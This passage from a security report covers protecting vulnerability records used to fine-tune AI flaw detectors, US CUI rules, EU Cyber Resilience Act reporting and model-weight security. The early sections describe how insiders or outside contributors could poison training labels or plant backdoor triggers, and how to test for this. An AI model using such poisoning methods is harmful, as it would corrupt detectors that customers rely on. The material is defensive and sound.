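tests for that type. If the attack succeeds 41% of the time, six tests are enough. An honest detector also makes mistakes, so one failure proves nothing. The company should run the same tests on the previous version of the detector and on one trained only on public data, and investigate if the new version does much worse on one type.

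These tests can't find a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the trigger, and even then their fine-tuned models mostly behaved normally. The company could at least vary the features that an attacker might use as a trigger, such as comments, function names and code that never runs, and see whether the detector's answers change.

### Who may write to the corpus

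Anyone who can both add a record and set its label can poison the corpus without help. The company can have one person propose a label and another approve it, and let the engineers who train the model read the corpus but not change it. This makes tampering harder but not impossible, since the LiteLLM attacker got past a similar rule by using two engineers' accounts.

Limiting how many records each account can change also helps. If an account can change at most 20 records a month, an insider would need at least three months to reach the 50 poisoned examples at which the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo began to work reliably. But the same limit would let the insider swap 30 labels on ownership checks in two months. The company should therefore also track changes by type of flaw, since four changed labels are worth questioning in a set of 40 records even if they would not be in a set of 5,000.

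Code from public projects needs stricter treatment because outsiders can contribute to it. An outsider could publish a fix that removes one flaw and quietly leaves another, and the repaired version would enter the corpus labelled "safe". CodeQL would accept the pair if it didn't recognise the second flaw. The company can keep public records in a separate part of the corpus, use a snapshot instead of importing new commits automatically, and have someone read every example that involves login or access checks.

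Each record should name the person or project it came from. If the detector starts to overlook missing ownership checks, the company can train one adapter per contributor, each without that contributor's records, and run the ownership tests on all of them. If leaving out one contributor raises the detection rate from 20% to 85%, the company should examine that contributor's records, although the contributor may have honestly misunderstood what the label "safe" meant.

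## Rules and guidance for vulnerability information in the United States and the European Union

A company has to control who can read and change its vulnerability records, and public rules sometimes limit its choices. In the United States, federal rules protect vulnerability information that belongs to the government. In the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report some flaws in their products to public authorities, often before a fix exists. Neither set of rules deals with vector stores or fine-tuned models, so a company has to work out how the rules apply to copies of its records in these systems.

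### The US category for vulnerability information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that US agencies don't classify but must still protect. The National Archives keeps the public list of CUI categories, including "Information Systems Vulnerability Information". Its *CUI Category* page describes this category as information that could harm information systems if left unprotected. The sample record fits this description, and so would a list of unpatched servers.

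Whether the rules apply also depends on whose information it is. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2016), the rule that governs the programme, places duties on federal agencies, organisations that handle or receive CUI, and those that run federal systems for an agency. The vulnerability category is based on two sections of US law on the security of federal agencies' systems. If the invented company finds a missing ownership check in its own product, its record of the flaw is therefore probably not CUI, even if agencies are among its customers. But if the company runs the accounting software for an agency and records the same flaw in that installation, that record probably is CUI.

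A separate category covers vulnerability information at the Department of Homeland Security. The National Archives gives examples such as application names and versions, network details and system inventories. In the *CTIGuardian* experiment, software versions were among the details that leaked most often. A model that a contractor fine-tuned on the department's inventories could therefore leak protected information even if it revealed no vulnerabilities.

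The programme's detailed rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2021), include a section on safeguarding. For contractors' own computers, the standard is NIST's Special Publication 800-171. It was not written for AI, but several of its requirements apply naturally to the copies that AI projects create:

| Requirement | What it means for a corpus, vector store or adapter |
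|---|---|
| Give each user only the access they need | The engineer who trains a model gets the approved dataset, not the whole bug tracker |
| Control where the information goes | The training machine can't send files to outside services |
| Use multi-factor authentication | A stolen password alone doesn't open the vector store |
| Log what users do | The company can find out who copied an adapter |
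| Protect stored information | The company encrypts adapters and their backups |
| Erase storage before reusing it | The company wipes the training machine's disks after a project |

The standard is designed to keep information confidential and offers much less protection against tampering. A contractor could meet every requirement in the table and still train a detector on records whose labels an insider had swapped.

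### The EU duty to report exploited flaws

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect* explains that the Act also applies to manufacturers outside the EU whose products reach the EU market, while standalone cloud services generally fall outside it. The Act would cover the accounting software, since customers install it on their own servers. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market.

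Manufacturers must report a flaw once they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. Without such evidence, the invented company doesn't have to report any of its 100 unfixed flaws. Article 14 of the Act (official text on EUR-Lex) requires three reports. In the example below, the company learns at 9:00 on Monday 2 November 2026 that attackers are using the invoice flaw, and it releases the fix on 20 November.

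| Report | Deadline | In the example | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer learns of the exploitation | Tuesday 3 November, 9:00 | The EU countries where the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer learns of it | Thursday 5 November, 9:00 | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, countermeasures, and how sensitive the information is |
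| Final report | 14 days after a remedy is available | 4 December | The flaw's severity and impact, what is known about the attacker, details of the update |

The remedy doesn't have to be a software update. If the company advised customers on 4 November to switch off invoice lookups, and that advice counted as a mitigating measure, the final report would be due on 18 November, two days before the fix. The authorities could then receive a full description of the flaw while the software is still vulnerable.

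The company must also inform affected users, though the Act sets no deadline in hours. Fines for reporting failures can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### The reporting platform so far

Manufacturers submit these reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally the one in the country where the manufacturer makes its security decisions. That CSIRT then passes the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available.

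The European Commission had planned for the platform to be operational by 11 September 2026, and it opened that day. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported the launch three days later. The platform was not complete, however. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October, lists several gaps:

- Manufacturers can't yet report voluntarily, although the Act allows them to report flaws that nobody has exploited.
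- A company can't connect its own systems to the platform and has to enter each report by hand.
- The platform is available only in English.
- The countdown to the 72-hour report runs for 48 hours from the submission of the early warning, not for 72 hours from the moment the manufacturer learned of the attack.

The faulty countdown usually ends before the legal deadline. If the invented company sent its early warning at 11:00 on Monday, the platform would show the next report as due at 11:00 on Wednesday, 22 hours too soon. But if the company sent the early warning six hours late, the countdown would end six hours after the legal deadline.

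If the platform is down, manufacturers must submit the report when it returns, although they can contact their CSIRT directly in the meantime. The platform was upgraded to version 1.2.1 on 20 October, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page. These descriptions show that the platform accepts reports, but not whether the authorities act on them quickly enough to protect anyone.

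A company can appoint one main representative and up to 20 others, each of whom can open every report the company has submitted. Their accounts use multi-factor authentication, which is stronger than the password alone that protected the Bugzilla account at Mozilla. Still, the invented company should appoint only two or three people, which is enough to cover holidays and leaves fewer accounts to attack.

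### A central collection as a target

The duty to report unfixed flaws was controversial before the Act passed. R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) reproduces a letter that security experts sent to EU lawmakers in October 2023. EFF, a digital rights organisation that signed the letter, put the number of experts at 56, from organisations including Google, Panasonic and Trend Micro.

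The experts warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to a real-time database of unfixed flaws, which would be a "tempting target" for attackers. They said that intruders had already stolen such information from some of the best-protected organisations, and that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists. They also feared that governments would use the reports for spying, and that researchers would hesitate to report flaws if every disclosure set off a series of government notifications.

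The experts mainly proposed that manufacturers report a flaw only after a fix was available, and that the law ban agencies from using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attacks. Lawmakers adopted neither proposal in the reporting articles. However, the final definition covers only exploitation by a malicious actor, which leaves out the good-faith research the experts wanted to exempt.

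The final Act also requires less detail at the start than the draft, *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2022), which required details of the vulnerability within 24 hours. The early warning requires hardly any technical information, and the 72-hour report requires only general information. Where no remedy exists, ENISA's rules for the platform must limit sharing to people who need to know.

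CSIRTs can also delay passing a report on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows this if sharing a report would do more harm than good, ordinary restrictions on handling it would not be enough, and one of these conditions applies:

- The manufacturer expects to have a remedy within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough information for someone to build an attack from it.
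- The CSIRT can give the others enough information to protect systems without sharing everything.
- The CSIRT is acting as an intermediary in a coordinated disclosure between a researcher and the manufacturer.

A CSIRT may also withhold a report from a counterpart that has had a security breach or can't keep the information safe, and may stop sharing through the platform if someone has broken into it.

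The sample record would be a good candidate for a delay. The flaw takes little skill to exploit, and since a developer has already written the fix, the company might be able to release it within 72 hours. If the company missed that deadline, the CSIRT would have to share the report unless another condition applied.

ENISA normally receives the report at the same time as the first CSIRT, even if that CSIRT delays sharing it with others. A manufacturer can request an exception in its 72-hour notification, for example if it believes wider sharing would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then receives only limited information, and the CSIRT decides whether to accept the request and when to release the rest.

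A simple calculation illustrates how much a delay could help. Suppose each authority that receives a report has a 1% chance of a break-in each year. If the product is available in all 27 EU countries, 27 CSIRTs and ENISA may receive the report, and the chance that an intruder gets into at least one of them is

1 − 0.99²⁸ ≈ 25%.

If only the first CSIRT and ENISA hold the report, the chance is about 2%. The true probabilities are unknown, and break-ins may well be related because intruders could use the same method against several authorities. An intruder who gets into the platform could also reach many reports at once, whichever CSIRTs have permission to read them.

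The platform's collection of unfixed flaws is probably much smaller than the experts feared. Google counted 141 exploited flaws worldwide in the first eight months of 2026, or about 18 a month. If manufacturers reported all of them and took a month to fix each one, the platform would hold about 18 unfixed flaws at a time. By comparison, open-source maintainers had almost 1,500 unresolved reports from Anthropic alone in May. But every flaw on the platform has already worked in a real attack, so a thief would not have to sort through false alarms. The collection will also grow when voluntary reporting begins.

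The provisions for delay therefore address much of the objection about theft, but not the one about spying. The first CSIRT still has the full report during a delay, and the reporting articles don't prohibit a government from using it for intelligence or set a date by which the authorities must delete it.

### Whether the rules apply to datasets and models

The US rules for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) protect information regardless of the kind of file that contains it. If an organisation copies a CUI record into a training corpus or the text of a vector store, the copy needs the same protection as the original. The status of embeddings stored without the text is less clear, but attackers can often reconstruct short passages from them, so the organisation should treat them as copies too.

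Model weights are harder to classify, because a model may not have memorised every record. The CUI rule took effect in 2016, before companies fine-tuned language models on such records, and it has no test for deciding when weights contain a document. A contractor would be wise to ask its agency before training a model on CUI records. It should also keep them out of shared models, because a few dozen CUI records in a training set of 5,000 could bring the whole adapter under federal rules.

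From December 2027, the EU Act will require manufacturers to identify and document the vulnerabilities in their products, so every manufacturer it covers will need at least a basic vulnerability history. Its requirements for handling vulnerabilities contain no rules on protecting these records inside the company or using them to train a model.

A model that the company uses only internally is not a product on the EU market. If the company sold a code scanner that contained the adapter, the scanner would be a product under the Act. A customer who extracted embargoed records from it might be exploiting a vulnerability in the scanner, and the company might have to report that within 24 hours.

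Theft of the records could also trigger the reporting duty. Besides exploited flaws, manufacturers must report severe incidents, which include those "capable of negatively affecting" a product's ability to protect important data or functions. Theft of instructions for an unfixed flaw arguably qualifies, because it makes every customer easier to attack, but the text does not mention stolen bug records, so the question remains open. If such thefts count, a company in F5's position would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning about the intrusion and inform affected users. F5 took 67 days to disclose the theft publicly. The case for requiring a report would be much weaker if the stolen item were an adapter containing only old, fixed flaws.

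### Guidance on AI data and model weights

In May 2025, the US agencies CISA and NSA and partners in other countries published joint guidance on securing the data that AI systems use. It recommends that organisations generally classify the output of an AI system at the same level as its input. If the invented company applies this rule to a trained model as well, the model gets the level of its most sensitive training record:

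level(model) = max(level(r₁), level(r₂), …, level(rₙ)),

where r₁ to rₙ are the records. Suppose the company uses level 1 for records that all its developers may read, level 2 for restricted records and level 3 for flaws under embargo. An adapter trained on 4,999 level-1 records and the sample record would be at level 3, and so would its answers. Leaving out that one record would reduce the adapter to level 1.

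This rule is sometimes too strict. A score from a model like Microsoft's bug classifier can safely have a lower protection level than the training data, but the model file still needs protection.

The rule can also be too lenient. An adapter that has learned the pattern in the forty records about missing ownership checks should be at level 2 even if every record is at level 1. NIST has a related project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. The version it proposed in August 2025 included controls for organisations that fine-tune predictive models, which would include flaw detectors.

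In 2024, RAND, a US research organisation, published a report on protecting model weights from theft. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand, including amateurs at level 1, criminal groups and insiders at level 3, and the most capable states' top-priority operations at level 5. Its recommendations include storing weights in few places and reducing the number of people who can access them.

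A small accounting software company could reasonably aim for level 3. A state-backed group attacked F5, so a supplier whose products guard many other companies' networks probably needs level 4, which is much more expensive.

RAND was concerned with the weights of the most advanced models, which are so large that copying them takes time and produces noticeable traffic. If outgoing data were limited to 1 GB a day, stealing a 14 GB base model would take two weeks, but stealing a 17 MB adapter would take less than half an hour at the same average speed. The company therefore has to prevent people from copying the adapter at all, for example by storing it only on the training machine and the server that runs it.

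### Access rules for the sample record

How long the sample record needs protection depends mostly on when customers install the fix. If the number of vulnerable servers halves every h days, the time until only a share s is still vulnerable is

t = h · log₂(1 / s).

With h = 30 and s = 5%, t is about 130 days. The company could base its rules on this date:

| Right | Until the fix is released | Next 130 days | Afterwards |
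|---|---|---|---|
| Read the record | Security team and the developers repairing the flaw | Security team and the invoice project's developers | All developers |
| Train a model on it | Nobody | Nobody | The training system, from the signed dataset |
| Find it through the assistant | Only people who may read the record | Only people who may read the record | All developers |
| Export it | The representative who reports to the authorities | The same representative | The head of security approves each copy |

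The assistant needs a permission check like the one in HackerOne's Hai to enforce the third row. The representative should use the record to write reports to the authorities but not attach it, because the Act doesn't require reports to include the steps to reproduce the flaw or the code for the fix. Sending the record to a hosted AI model or an outside labelling service also counts as an export.

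Waiting 130 days before training excludes little data. If the company fixes 20 flaws a month, about 87 of its 4,900 fixed flaws, or 1.8%, are too recent to use at any given time. The wait doesn't protect customers who never update. For a flaw that could do exceptional damage, the company could permanently leave out the steps to reproduce it and train only on the code.

The developers may query the adapter because they may read every record it was trained on, but only the training system and the model server may read its file. An engineer who wants to experiment can work on the training machine instead of downloading a copy. If an adapter has learned a pattern that the company considers sensitive, only the security team should query it.

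The company should delete an old adapter, including any backup copies, once its replacement has passed the tests. It can keep the adapter's hash and provenance record, which reveal little and help to trace problems later. If the replacement turns out to be faulty, the company can retrain the old version from the saved dataset, although the result may not be identical.

EU manufacturers have to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after placing a product on the market. The documentation includes security test reports and descriptions of how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities, but not a training corpus or an adapter. The manufacturer can therefore delete a corpus or adapter without breaking this rule, unless the corpus contains the only copy of a required test report.

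The company should keep its access logs for longer than a year, given what may have happened at F5. If its employees ask 10,000 questions a month and each question fetches ten records, the log grows by 100,000 entries monthly. At 100 bytes each, without the text of the answers, two years of entries take up 240 MB, so storage costs don't justify deleting them early.
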